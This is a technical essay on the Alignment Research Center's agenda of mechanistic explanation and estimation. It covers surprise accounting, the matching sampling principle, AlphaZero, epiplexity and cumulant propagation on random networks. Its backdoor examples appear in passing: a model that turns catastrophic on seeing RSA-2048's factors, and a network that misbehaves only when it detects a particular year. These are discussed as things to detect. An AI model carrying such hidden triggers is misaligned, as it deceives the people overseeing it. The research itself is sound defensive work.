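The glider fits in a block of nine cells, so describing it takes nine bits. There are 512 ways to fill such a block, and a program could simulate each of them for a few hundred steps using a small fraction of the computation needed for one run of the model. But a pattern of 250 cells is one of $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$, too many for any search to try.

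Christiano's repair is to consider why a pattern affects the sensors at all. Gliders produce a large correlation only because the model simulates enough random cells for gliders to appear often. An algorithm that uses as much computation to examine random cells as the model uses to simulate them will therefore find gliders as quickly as the model produces them. The explanation can be larger than the rules because the algorithm finds it by running the rules instead of guessing it bit by bit.

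The same reasoning applies to the pattern of 250 cells. When 10% of cells are alive, a typical pattern of that size has a probability of around $10^{-35}$ at any given place on the starting grid. This is too rare for the pattern to produce a visible correlation by appearing ready-made. If the pattern does produce one, the rules must assemble it from more common pieces, and an algorithm that runs the rules can detect that assembly.

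Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than "finding and running the model itself". He says only that ARC hadn't found a clear counterexample. But coming across a structure is easier than recognizing it as the cause. A run that contains the 250-cell pattern also contains millions of irrelevant cells. To isolate the right ones, an algorithm might trace back which cells affected the sensors, or delete cells and run the model again. The conjecture could still be true if this takes a few extra runs, but it may be false if the number of extra runs grows with the size of the pattern. The frequency argument doesn't settle which is the case.

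### Structures that are rare but decisive

The repair works only for structures that occur often, but the behavior that worries ARC is rare. Christiano mentions that an acorn, a small arrangement of cells that expands for a long time, might also cause the sensor pattern. He isn't sure that an acorn can trigger the sensors in the right order, but for illustration he assigns this event a probability of 0.000001%. At that rate, an algorithm that finds a glider after examining about 25,000 random places would have to examine about 100 million to find the acorn.

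If the explanation only has to account for the average correlation, the acorn hardly matters, because it adds almost nothing to the average. But suppose some pattern appears once in a trillion cells and destroys whatever the scientists care about, so that its probability is the one number they need. Simulating 1,000 steps around one sensor requires a grid of about four million cells, since an effect can spread one cell per step in every direction. About four in a million runs on a grid that size would contain the pattern, so an explainer with only enough compute for a single run would almost certainly miss it.

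Training enlarges the budget because it runs the model many times. Any structure frequent enough to influence the weights must have appeared during training, when the explainer could observe it. Observing training also helps explain some behaviors that never occur in it. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No search over inputs would find the factors, but the model must detect them somehow, perhaps by multiplying two numbers and comparing the product with a stored copy of RSA-2048. Training must have put that test in the weights, and an explainer might describe it without ever triggering it.

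The difficult case is a dangerous structure that training didn't put there and ordinary runs almost never produce. It would arise when simple parts interact in a combination that has not yet occurred. A glider is harmless and common, but the rules of the Game of Life also allow elaborate machines, including ones that would mislead the scientists about whether a glider had passed. The frequency argument gives the explainer no efficient way to find these. The explainer would have to derive them from the rules, which might take far more computation than running the model.

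### Was it a glider this time?

An explainer that misses rare causes could still be useful if it can detect when the usual cause is absent. This seems easy in the glider example. The explanation is that five cells form a glider and nothing gets in its way. When the sensors fire 100 steps apart again, one can check whether both conditions held in the model, and they won't have if an acorn caused the reading.

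Christiano wants a method that works without anyone reading the explanation. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation in the training data and acorns for the rest. The scientists set the threshold for an acceptable explanation at 99.9%. For each new reading, they search for an acceptable explanation that doesn't cover it, and if they find one, they flag the reading as possibly not caused by a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for 99.99%, so the method flags every reading that an acorn causes, even if the scientists didn't know about acorns.

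The method also wrongly flags gliders that come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits a stream of them. These gliders cause the sensor pattern in the usual way, but they did not form at random on the starting grid, as the original explanation assumes. Christiano thinks this could be a serious problem, since the scientists wanted to detect gliders and instead have a detector of anything unusual. He suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the glider in flight rather than its origin, but he is not sure this will work.

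Another problem is that the method would flag every new case. Each one has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of distant cells. One can split the glider explanation into a part for grids with that property and a part for grids without it, then drop the first part. What remains still accounts for nearly all the training data but doesn't cover the new case. So an explanation can account for how often something happens and still leave it unclear which new cases it covers. Christiano hopes to forbid such splits on the grounds that the argument about gliders doesn't depend on the rare property.

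### The matching sampling principle

The 2022 argument compared how much computation it takes to find a structure and to find its explanation, but it did not define how good the explanation has to be. In 2025 ARC adopted a standard, the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a mechanistic algorithm should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can.

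The full statement concerns an architecture $M$, the layout of a network without its weights $\theta$. The network takes two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and outputs a number. The goal is to estimate the average output over all $x$ for a given $c$. A tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much work the estimator may do. The benchmark is an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, which is 10,000 samples when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

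ARC conjectures that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$ such that, for all weights $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

- It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
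- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than the error of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

- It is mechanistic.

The right side of the inequality is the expected squared error of sampling, since averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ independent samples divides the variance by $1/\varepsilon^2$. The random inputs can still represent realistic ones, because the first part of the network can be a generator that turns random bits into, for instance, pictures of animals.

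ARC's first version had a loophole. It had no context, so the explanation could state the network's average output and the estimator could copy it. With a context of 100 random bits, there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many for the explanation to list, so it has to contain something that helps with most of them. ARC doesn't require accuracy for every context, because a context could encode an arbitrary computer program. The explanation can't depend on the context, so the estimator would have to analyze the hardest possible program without help.

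The limit on length preserves the assumption Christiano started from in 2022. ARC's practical reason for the limit is that an explainer should be able to update the explanation as quickly as training updates the weights. Its philosophical reason is that an object with much more structure than its own size could hold would itself be an outrageous coincidence. The Game of Life seems to violate this, since 200 bits of rules produce arbitrarily large patterns, but the estimator can use the time it is allowed to run the rules and find the gliders. The explanation only needs to supply what the estimator can't compute in that time.

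The principle also shares the weakness with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$, and the network outputs 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. The variance is about $p$, so the permitted squared error is about $\varepsilon^2 p$. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, which is within the limit when $p$ is below $\varepsilon^2$. With $p = 10^{-18}$ and enough time for a million runs, the limit is $10^{-24}$ and the error is $10^{-36}$. An estimator could therefore match sampling and still miss the catastrophe, as a million samples would.

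ARC hopes to handle rare events indirectly. If a mechanistic estimator matches sampling for all possible weights, ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. This expectation is reasonable for cases like the three independent conditions with a probability of one in a million each, but it is an additional conjecture that proving the principle would not establish.

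### A circuit that uses ten of its hundred inputs

ARC uses an example to explain why it expects a mechanistic estimator to keep up with sampling. In the example, a circuit has 100 input bits and one output. A simple heuristic estimate puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. A sample of 10,000 inputs is enough to detect the difference. If the outputs were independent, a gap this large could not arise by chance across $2^{100}$ inputs, so there must be a reason for it.

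One possible reason is that only the first ten bits affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and an average of 0.49 means the circuit outputs 1 in about 502 of them. For 1,024 coin flips, the typical deviation from 512 heads is 16, so a shortfall of ten is unremarkable. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits have no effect, but not the figure of 49%, which has no further reason behind it. The estimator finds that figure by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases.

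If there isn't time to run all the cases, the estimator runs as many as it can and counts each remaining one as one half. Sampling instead assumes that the remaining cases resemble those already sampled. If the circuit behaves like a random function of its ten relevant bits, the typical errors are as follows.

| Runs of the circuit | Error of sampling | Error of the mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
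| 64 | 6.3 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 512 | 2.2 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 percentage points | 0 |

At 512 runs the mechanistic estimate is only twice as accurate. ARC expects many networks to have a range of tolerances like this, where most of the remaining uncertainty is about unstructured details. This is why the principle only requires the estimator to match sampling. The example also makes the estimator's task look easy, because "only ten bits matter" is a simple fact to write down. ARC allows that the other 90 bits might cancel out for complicated structural reasons, in which case most of the difficulty would be finding the explanation.

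### An explainer for every training algorithm

The principle so far only claims that an explanation exists. ARC's train-and-explain statement adds that an algorithm can produce it during training. The order of its parts matters:

1. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, such that
2. for every training algorithm $T$, which turns a seed $s$ into weights $T(s)$, there is an explainer $E$, which turns the same seed into an explanation $E(s)$ and takes at most a constant multiple of the time that $T$ takes, such that
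3. for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimator is mechanistic, takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and has a squared error no larger than that of sampling, on average over random contexts and random seeds.

Because the explainer receives the seed, it can replay the whole training run and observe every update. The replay takes as much compute as the training did, and the statement allows a constant multiple of that amount for everything else. ARC would accept an explainer that doubles the total compute. The statement would also allow one that multiplies it by a million, as long as the factor stays the same for larger networks, so the statement could be true but of no practical use.

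The statement is easier to satisfy than it first appears because the explainer may depend on the training algorithm. Suppose a training algorithm contains one fixed large number and trains networks whose behavior depends on that number's prime factors. An explainer for that algorithm may already contain the factors, even if nobody knows how to find them. The statement guarantees that such an explainer exists but gives no method for constructing it from the training algorithm.

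In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how this might work for chess programs. He expects gradient descent to learn the explanation for a neural network. For a hand-written program, people would also have to write part of the explanation by hand, which he conjectures would not be much harder than designing the program. Gradient descent produces a great variety of networks, so one explainer for it would cover most of what ARC needs.

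The estimator, however, comes before the training algorithm in the statement, so the same estimator has to work for every way of training a given architecture. Its only information about a particular run is the weights and the explanation. The statement doesn't separately limit the explanation's length, but the explainer's running time does, and at a loose tolerance the estimator has time to read only a small part of a very long explanation. ARC also does not require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation.

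The guarantee is an average over seeds. Suppose one seed in a million produces a network on which the estimate is completely wrong, with a squared error of 1, and the estimate is perfect for all other seeds. The average error is then $10^{-6}$. For a network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is $1/4$, so this failure is consistent with the statement until the estimator has time for 250,000 runs. A developer who trains one large model with a randomly chosen seed would be very unlikely to get the bad network. But a developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest loss is no longer using a random seed. To apply the statement, we would have to count the whole selection process as the training algorithm, and the explainer would have to follow the discarded runs too.

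The version without training is a special case in which both algorithms have unlimited time. The training algorithm can then pick the worst possible weights, and the explainer can pick the most helpful explanation. ARC also expects the explainer to succeed when it has the same limits on time or memory as the training algorithm, whatever those limits are.

Compression is one possible way to build an explainer. If the weights have structure that would mislead an estimator, a shorter program should be able to generate them quickly, and an estimator that works for weights without structure could then work on that program. ARC considers this promising but concedes in its post that it is unclear whether an explainer would have enough time to find the shorter program during training.

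### What a counterexample would need

A counterexample would be a training procedure whose product provably takes far more computation to explain than to find. Several apparent counterexamples don't qualify.

A counterexample has to be a training procedure that works for networks of every size, with the computation needed to explain them growing faster than the computation needed to train them. One hard-to-explain network isn't enough, because an explainer could contain whatever explains it, such as the number theory behind why $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is nearly a whole number. A constant-factor bound only limits how computation grows with network size. If training a network of size $n$ took time proportional to $n^2$ and every explainer took at least $n^3$, explaining a network of size one million would take about a million times as long as training it. Christiano has said that ARC is prepared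 to give up on any method that scales worse than training, although the failure of one method wouldn't prove that all explainers fail.

A procedure that hides a secret in the network also fails as a counterexample if the secret comes from the seed. If the procedure multiplies two random primes and stores only the product in the weights, the explainer still has access to the primes from the step that generated them. In a counterexample, the procedure would have to produce a structure without computing the reason for it, for example by trying changes and keeping whatever works. It would also have to do this for a large enough share of seeds to affect the average.

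The hardest part of refuting the statement is that ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and accuracy, because they describe what sampling achieves. Without the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, the statement would be true and would need no explainer. A refutation would therefore have to start from a property that every mechanistic estimator must have, and ARC would have to accept that property as necessary.

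Until then, the evidence will come from ARC's attempts to build explainers for particular cases. In June 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and turned into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Such failure would lower confidence in the claim but not refute it, because there might be a good explainer that nobody has thought of. To rule that out, someone would have to present a training procedure and prove that, for every mechanistic estimator, every sufficiently accurate explainer eventually takes more compute than any fixed multiple of the compute used in training.

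## A lucky draw and AlphaZero: when the history is short but predicts little

The simplest way to produce something improbable is to draw at random many times and keep the best result. For example, a procedure could draw a million random truth tables and keep the one with the most ones. Each table has 1,024 entries, one for every ten-bit input, and each entry is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. In ARC's terms this procedure is a training algorithm, because it turns a seed into weights, which here are the entries of the table it keeps.

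The share of ones in a single random table averages 50%, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1/2}{\sqrt{1024}}=\frac{1}{64}$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. The best of a million draws typically lies a little under 4.9 standard deviations above the average. The winning table therefore has about 57.6% ones, or 590 where one would expect 512. A single random table does this well about once in 1.5 million draws, which amounts to between 20 and 21 bits of surprise. The search accounts for $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$ bits. Since the two figures match, surprise accounting gives no reason to look for a further explanation.

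Nothing in the table would provide one anyway. It has 78 more ones than expected, but no feature distinguishes those 78 from the other 512. Entry 300, for example, is a 1 because the random number generator happened to produce a 1 there. The excess exists only because the procedure discarded the other 999,999 tables.

"It was luck" can still be the wrong explanation. Suppose the winning table had 66% ones, which is ten standard deviations above the average. That would be about 77 bits of surprise, so a search would need around $10^{23}$ draws to produce it by chance. A million draws could not account for it, and one would look for another cause, such as a faulty generator. The same arithmetic limits how much luck a developer can claim for a real model. For example, choosing the best of 100 training runs accounts for less than 7 bits of surprise.

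Anyone who knows how the table arose can predict its share of ones to within about 0.4 percentage points without reading any entries. They also know that if the function had another 1,024 entries that the search never counted, only about half of those would be ones. But for any particular input in the table, they can do no better than guess 1, which is right 57.6% of the time.

### Advice that the estimator cannot check

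On the lucky table, a mechanistic estimator that counts every unchecked case as one half is less accurate than sampling. After reading 512 of the 1,024 entries, it would estimate the share of ones at about 53.8%, which is 3.8 percentage points too low. An average over 512 random samples is typically off by only 2.2 points. Without advice, this estimator therefore violates the matching sampling principle.

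The explainer observed the whole search, so it can fix this by adding to its advice that the table is the best of a million random draws. The estimator then starts from 57.6%. Including that fact fits awkwardly with ARC's view that an explanation should describe structure and leave out accidents. ARC acknowledges the tension and refines the rule so that advice omits randomness that is unusual only by accident but includes unusual randomness that the training process caused.

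The estimator can't check such advice quickly. Reading all 1,024 entries would show whether the advice is correct, but an estimator with time for that wouldn't need the advice. Replaying the search would take about a million times as long as generating one table. Structural advice is often easier to check. For example, the estimator can check whether two halves of a circuit read the same input by tracing the wires.

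ARC is willing to let the estimator rely on advice it can't check, for two reasons. First, the train-and-explain statement already guarantees accuracy on average over seeds, whether or not the estimator can verify anything. Second, when a search finds an unrepresentative network by luck, the explainer can detect this but has no short, checkable way to demonstrate it. ARC takes the same view of the version without training. If an all-knowing adversary may choose the worst possible weights, the advice may include the fact that the weights were chosen this way.

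This seems reasonable when people have designed the explainer and have good grounds to think it accurate. It seems less reasonable if gradient descent learns the explanation, as Christiano hopes it can, because an explainer that missed some structure could attribute the discrepancy to luck, and the estimator would accept it. Comparing the claimed luck with the amount of selection would catch the worst cases, but it is much less clear how to count selection when the training algorithm follows a gradient instead of drawing complete networks at random.

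ARC also describes a variant for people who want verifiable advice. It multiplies the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, so the limit becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{|\theta|}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$$

where $|\theta|$ is the size of the weights and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of samples the estimator has to match. The lucky draw shows why this is enough. A number between one and a million identifies the winning table among the draws, and it takes 20 bits to write down. If those 20 bits count as the weights, the estimator may read about 20 entries for every sample.

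- With 42 samples or fewer, sampling is typically off by at least 7.6 points, so it does no better than an estimator that answers 50% without reading anything.
- With 52 samples or more, the estimator can read more than 1,024 entries, which is the whole table.
- In between, the estimator reads at least 860 entries and is off by little more than one point, while sampling is off by about seven.

The same approach works for larger searches. Choosing among $2^{|\theta|}$ random functions increases the squared error of a blind guess roughly in proportion to $|\theta|$, and $|\theta|$ times as many runs offset the increase. For a model the size of GPT-3, that would mean 175 billion times as many runs, which ARC doesn't expect anyone could do in practice.

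### A network with no training data

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Its network takes a board position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would alone. The program plays many games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network's outputs toward the moves the search chose and the results of the games, and the improved network plays the next games.

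The rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a seed therefore determine the final weights. The rules are the only facts about the outside world that enter the training, so everything the network does follows from a computation that people can write down. If ARC is right that all computational phenomena have explanations, AlphaZero's play has one, so AlphaZero is a clean test of ARC's position.

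Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to show that the standard measures of information give an odd answer here. They imply that the network learned almost nothing, although it is large and plays superbly. One of these measures is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string $x$ and stops:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

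Here $U$ is a fixed programming language, $p$ is a program in it and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Changing the language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A random string has a complexity about equal to its length, because no program much shorter than the string prints it.

The complexity of AlphaZero's weights is at most the combined length of the rules, the learning algorithm and the seed. If these take up 100 kilobytes and the weights take up 100 megabytes, the weights have a description a thousandth of their size. But running that description only repeats the training and produces the same weights.

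An even shorter program would play perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, but in chess or Go it would never finish. It also wouldn't predict what AlphaZero does, because AlphaZero makes mistakes. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, study the gap between strong and perfect play in games where they can look up the correct answer, including Connect Four. Where the network departs from perfect play, explaining its choice requires knowing something about that particular network as well as the rules.

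### Structure without a time limit

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish structure from noise, and a random string gets the highest score. Sophistication, which Koppel proposed in 1988, is an attempt to count only the structure. It divides the description of $x$ into a set $S$ that contains $x$ and whatever further bits are needed to pick $x$ out of $S$. The set has to be one in which $x$ looks like a random member. Sophistication is the complexity of the simplest such set:

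$$\min_S\{K(S) : K(x\mid S) > \log_2|S| - c\}$$

Here $K(x\mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $S$, and $c$ is a small allowance. A random string has almost no sophistication, because $S$ can be the set of all strings of the same length, which takes only a few words to describe. A string of zeros also has almost none, because $S$ can contain just that string.

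For the lucky table, $S$ can be all tables with at least 590 ones. There are about $2^{1003}$ of them, so picking one out takes about 1,003 bits, compared with 1,024 for an arbitrary table. The saving is the same 20 or so bits that measured the luck. An ARC researcher says that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. But "a random table with many ones" is a very short description of $S$, so the table has almost no sophistication, as one would hope.

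But AlphaZero also has little sophistication. The rules and the learning algorithm describe the set of networks that the training can produce, and the seed picks out one of them. However much the network has learned about chess, its sophistication is at most about the length of the training program. Like Kolmogorov complexity, sophistication puts no limit on running time, so a long computation does not increase it.

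Nobody could settle this question by proving that a particular network has high sophistication. As Finzi and colleagues explain, a theorem of Chaitin's implies that any formal system has a limit above which it cannot prove a specific string's complexity. On typical machines that limit is at most a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models encode terabytes.

Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in the 1980s, is roughly the time it takes to produce an object from its shortest description, or from one nearly as short. A string of zeros and a random string are both shallow, since a program can print either of them immediately. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep. Another short program might produce them much faster than training does, but nobody knows of one.

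The lucky table is shallow, even though finding it took a million draws. Finzi and colleagues mention that the random number generator in Jax, a machine learning library, works by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A program can therefore produce draw number 731,204 without producing the earlier ones. If that draw is the winning table, the program can contain the seed and this number and skip the search. Including the number makes the program 20 bits longer but reduces its work by a factor of about a million.

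The two histories represent very different amounts of computation, but both explain where an object came from without helping much to predict how it behaves. Someone who knows AlphaZero's history would expect the network to be strong, and would expect another seed to produce a strong network too. But they would still have to run the network to find out which move it would play in a given position, and play out games to find out how often it beats a certain opponent after losing its queen. An explanation in ARC's sense would let an estimator predict that rate at least as accurately as playing games for the same amount of computing time.

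Eric Jang, a researcher with a background in neural networks for robotics, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he has always found it mysterious how a network of about ten layers can stand in for such a deep search of the game. The history shows that training repeatedly adjusted the network to match the results of searches, but explaining how ten layers manage to do this requires studying the weights.

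### Longer but faster programs

In 2026 an ARC researcher proposed that the advice for AlphaZero could be a series of programs. The series would begin with the short program that repeats the training, and each later program would be longer but produce the network in less time. The proposal draws on time-bounded versions of the measures above, such as $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $t$ steps. As $t$ decreases, the shortest program gets longer, and the series follows this trade-off.

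For the lucky table, the series would have three programs. One searches through a million draws, one generates the winning draw from its number, 731,204, and one prints the 1,024 entries. None of them explains the excess of ones any better than the others, because that number is as arbitrary as the table.

For AlphaZero, neither end of the series is useful. The training program is too slow to use, and a program that prints the weights adds nothing to them. A useful explanation would have to be a program in between, much shorter than the weights and much faster than training. A program that contains a saved copy of the network from halfway through training would not qualify, because it is as long as one that prints the final weights, and slower. A program that did qualify would presumably contain knowledge that many weights share, such as roughly how much a queen is worth. This is a guess,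 since nobody has written such a program for AlphaZero.

The closest real example is KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020. According to Jang, it reduced the compute needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. But KataGo's training produces a different network, so it doesn't provide a faster description of AlphaZero's weights. Its success also shows that a training history is a poor explanation of why a network is strong, because different histories lead to similar strength.

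ARC hopes to find the middle programs by watching the training. Whenever a network learns a rule of thumb, such as which moves to consider when a Go board has a certain pattern, the explainer would add the rule to its advice. The researcher suspects that watching a network being made amounts to the same thing as finding a short, fast program that would make it, but he says ARC doesn't fully understand the connection.

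Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues introduce, is a formal version of structure under a time limit. Among all probabilistic models $P$ that run within time $T$, they choose the one that minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $X$ is the data, $|P|$ is the length of the model as a program, and the other term is the number of bits needed to specify the data once one has the model. The length of the best model is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits count as noise. The split depends on the time limit. With unlimited time, the best description of a Game of Life grid is the rules and the starting position. With little time, it pays to have a longer model that includes gliders and how they move.

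This gives a more sensible answer for AlphaZero, since a model that has to run quickly can't repeat the training and needs to contain what the training found. But the theory is still far from covering real networks. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They concede that this is very little structure, much less than the growth they see with some natural data would give.

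They also estimate epiplexity from training runs. One of their methods uses only the loss curve and measures the area between it and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per word to 3 bits over a million words, the area is 2.5 million bits. A training history can therefore show roughly how much structure a network absorbed, but an estimator would also need to know what that structure is.

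### Compression as an explanation

ARC's compression proposal would put a short, fast program to direct use. It treats the weights as a program $\theta$. ARC calls $\theta$ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program $\theta'$ can construct $\theta$, in time proportional to the length of $\theta$, and then run it. The proposal has two parts:

1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
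2. For any other program, use an efficient compression as the advice. The estimator checks that the compression really produces $\theta$ and then applies the method from part 1 to the compressed program.

This would turn the hardest cases into typical ones. A structured network is very unusual among all networks, but its compressed form should resemble a random program if nobody can compress it further. ARC already has estimators for some kinds of random network. It would consider one for random recurrent networks a major advance, because such networks reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation.

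The estimator can check this kind of advice by running the compressed program once, but the approach still assumes that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the weights compressible.

Neither of the histories in this section is an efficient compression. AlphaZero's training program is short enough, but running it takes vastly longer than writing out the weights. The lucky table's excess of ones saves only about 20 bits out of 1,024, and the instructions for decoding the shorter version would probably take more bits than that. An estimator built for incompressible programs would therefore treat the table as typical and output 50%. So compression might account for structure, but the advice would still have to include luck separately, in a form that the estimator can't check.

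The AlphaZero case depends on whether a compression exists that is both short and fast, and whether an explainer can find it during training. ARC's researcher calls this part of the agenda half-baked, because ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He says that good toy examples would be a huge win.

A small network trained by self-play on Connect Four might be one, because the correct result of every position is available and researchers could compare the network's mistakes with an estimator's predictions. Studying it could also produce evidence against the compression approach. Suppose someone showed that no significantly shorter program could construct the network quickly, but the best estimator for unstructured weights mispredicted its results by far more than lucky selection during training could explain. The network would then have a surprising property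 that is neither luck nor compressible structure, and the approach provides no guidance for that case.

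## Small trained networks: what has been explained so far

Connect Four would be an ambitious test, because the networks ARC has explained are much simpler. Its results range from networks with random weights, which have no learned structure, to networks with a few hundred trained weights, where its methods stop working. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy or average output as an explanation, and usually judges the estimate by whether it matches sampling.

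### Random networks

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a layered network in which every neuron takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) try to estimate an MLP's average output when its weights are random but known and its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network.

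The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. For two variables, the definition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\kappa(X,Y)$$

where $\kappa(X,Y)$ is the covariance. If the covariance is unknown and one sets it to zero, this becomes the presumption of independence. Cumulant propagation makes the same kind of assumption about every cumulant above a chosen order $K$:

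1. Start with the inputs, which have variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each weighted sum, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are suited to normal distributions. Use it to calculate the cumulants of the output up to order $K$, and drop the remaining terms.
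4. Repeat for every layer and return the average at the last one.

A tiny network shows what the dropped terms cost. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two neurons compute $z_1=x_1$ and $z_2=0.6x_1+0.8x_2$. The network's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big)$$

After the first ReLU, each neuron has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. Ignoring their covariance gives the difference between the two neurons a variance of 0.68, and treating that difference as normally distributed gives an estimated average output of 0.33. Including the covariance, which is 0.18, lowers the variance of the difference to 0.32 and the estimate to 0.23. The true average is 0.18. The remaining error arises because the difference is not normally distributed. It is exactly 0 whenever $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative, which happens 35%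 of the time. Higher-order cumulants would capture some of this departure from normality. The error is also smaller in a wide network, where each sum combines hundreds of neurons and is closer to normal.

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the method's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. To achieve this, the method has to treat single neurons specially. Two different neurons in a wide random network have a covariance of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so terms containing high powers of it are negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so the same terms matter there. When Wu and colleagues removed their corrections for this, the error no longer fell with width.

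For small enough errors, the fastest version of the method provably needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLU and measure error against an average over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that hardly affect the count, so the advantage in practice may be smaller.

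The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, then estimated how often it does. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling with that budget would almost always give an estimate of zero. This is the best evidence so far that an estimator can predict events it has never observed. But high values in a random network come from the tail of a fairly smooth distribution, whereas a trained network that misbehaves only when it detects a particular year contains a specific mechanism unlike anything in a random network.

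### What happens in deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. At width 256 and $K=3$, going from four layers to 32 would make this bound 512 times as large.

When ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on these methods, it acknowledged that they break down as networks get deeper. Contestants receive the weights of random MLPs and estimate each network's average output within a fixed computing budget, using any method they like. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The best methods in the first phase, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

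For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organizers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowers the ratio of depth to width, $L/n$, to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's method already worked well. A win for mechanistic methods in this phase would therefore be little evidence about deeper networks. The first phase's result is some evidence against ARC's expectation, but a better mechanistic method may exist that no contestant found.

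These networks have random weights, so they have no training history to explain. ARC starts with them because it hopes to take an estimator that works for random weights and adapt it at each step of training.

Wu and colleagues used such an estimator to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using gradients of the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. A better estimator might treat the weights as a random part plus a structured part that training selected, but it would need a source of information about the structured part.

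### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, which ARC described in 2025, uses an MLP with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights $w_j$ into the hidden neurons are random and stay fixed. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example or small batch, trains only the weights $v_j$ from the hidden neurons to the output. Before a final activation function, the network computes

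$$f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

Cumulant propagation relies on low-order cumulants being the largest, as they typically are with random weights. Training can set the $v_j$ so that the low-order contributions of different neurons cancel and the high-order ones add up. ARC therefore doesn't expect the method to work here, even though half of the network is still random.

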